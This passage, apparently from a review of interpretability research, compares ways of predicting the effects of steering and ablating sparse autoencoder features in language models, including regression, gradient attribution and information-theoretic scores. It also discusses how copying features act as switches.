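| Spread over many directions | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No pattern identified | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |

A feature with the same effect everywhere belongs in the top row, which is nearly empty. The bottom row is less informative because it contains features that only failed every test for a pattern. The classification also depends on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues call reporting conventions rather than universal constants. They examined only one layer of one model, but their results still agree with the low stability that Duan found in the same model.

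The factual features come closer than the others to having a fixed meaning, but removing the "France" feature still changes different words on different prompts, and might favour other countries or other languages. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be easy to interpret and have a causal effect even if changing it doesn't push the output in a fixed direction.

### Choosing features from recorded activations

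Most researchers find candidate features by recording which ones are active when a model shows a given behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such records generally can't determine what an intervention would do. In one of their examples, which resembles the copying machine with two matching wires, two activations are always equal and the output copies the second. A regression on the first activation predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

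The general proof takes any function that fits all the recorded activations and outputs, and adds a term that is zero for every recorded activation but not for those altered by the intervention. The new function fits the records equally well but predicts a different effect. The records therefore can't determine the effect whenever an intervention pushes activations, on average, in a direction in which the records never vary. In the study's data, where each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, nearly all of a typical steering push was in such directions.

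Someone with access to the model's weights can do better by computing a gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly. Multiplying the planned change by the gradient and averaging over prompts gives a prediction of an intervention's effect, which Guo and colleagues call the attribution. They compared it with regression in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2 on eleven tasks, mostly factual recall, word puzzles and arithmetic. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755.

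For features selected by one recent discovery method, the attribution was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the regression slope. Small steering experiments agreed almost exactly with the attribution. When the researchers ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and regression in 17% to 35%. Regression did badly partly because it used only the last token. Many features were active only at earlier tokens, so regression predicted zero effect for them, which counted as wrong.

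The methods also ranked the features differently. In 28 comparisons of how strongly features steer the answer, the attribution ranked the most effective feature first 16 times, the discovery method's own statistic did so 3 times, and the regression slope did so once.

The attribution takes little compute and helps identify which features affect an answer, but it is a limited substitute for specificity. It covers only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't reveal side effects. Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel in its average. It also stopped working for most features when the push was five times a feature's highest recorded activation.

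Information measures computed from records have this problem too. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, scores a feature by the mutual information between whether it fires and which of two collections of text the model is processing. For example, a feature that fires on 60% of one collection and 20% of the other scores 0.12 bits. Nobody sets the feature, so the score measures how well the feature identifies the collection, not how much control it gives over the output.

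Morise then uses these scores to design a steering vector. The method uses only the autoencoder's weights and the recorded firing rates to calculate how a small push should change those rates. It then chooses the push that should bring them closest to the rates of a target collection. The test covered seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or evidence. For five of the seven kinds, the vectors made Gemma 2 9B ask the intended kind more often than a written instruction did. Another language model judged the results.

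In a separate experiment, Morise intervened by adding the vector at one token in Llama 3.1 8B. This changed the firing rates in that layer and four later ones, and their divergence from the target collection rose and fell smoothly with the strength of the added vector. The divergence is an information measure computed under intervention, but it isn't specificity, because it compares the result at each strength with a fixed target, not with the results at other strengths.

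Morise also found that the features most useful for steering weren't always the most distinctive. In a test of steering towards safer responses, six of the ten most influential features had no obvious connection to safety or refusal, and tended to activate on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Guo and colleagues similarly found that features that accompany a behaviour may not be the ones that change it.

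### Ranking features that act as switches

Most features have different effects on different prompts, so a single pooled score is not enough to rank them. A feature can rank near the top or the bottom depending on whether a researcher pools the prompts or averages over them. Features that help a model copy are an example.

Suppose each prompt contains one of four equally likely words, and a feature is equally likely to be on or off. The model copies the prompt's word when the feature is on and picks one of the other three at random when it is off.

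| Effect that the researcher scores | Specificity |
|---|---|
| Next word, averaged over prompts | 1 bit |
| Next word, with prompts pooled | 0 |
| Whether the model copies the word | 1 bit |

The pooled score is zero because all four words are equally common whether the feature is on or off. The feature's effect also points in a different direction for each word, so Hoang and colleagues would probably classify it as spread over many directions. Yet the feature controls copying perfectly. It is analogous to polymerase, and the prompt is analogous to DNA.

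Real copying features may work in a similar way, at least as a group. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine features together in one task, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they removed nine others that were about as active, accuracy was 93.6% on average. They chose the original nine because they were active on nearly every example, which doesn't show that any one of them is a switch.

A ranking by range of influence tends to put selectors above a switch like this one. Scoring copying as a yes-or-no effect, as one can for a gene knockout, avoids this problem but produces ties, because a feature that stops copying by making the model produce nonsense could also score 1 bit.

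Side-effect scores can break such ties. If two features both control whether the model copies, the one whose removal leaves the model's other abilities intact better explains copying. To find it, researchers would have to remove the features one at a time and test the model on other tasks. Hoang and colleagues tested each group of features only on the task they had chosen it for.
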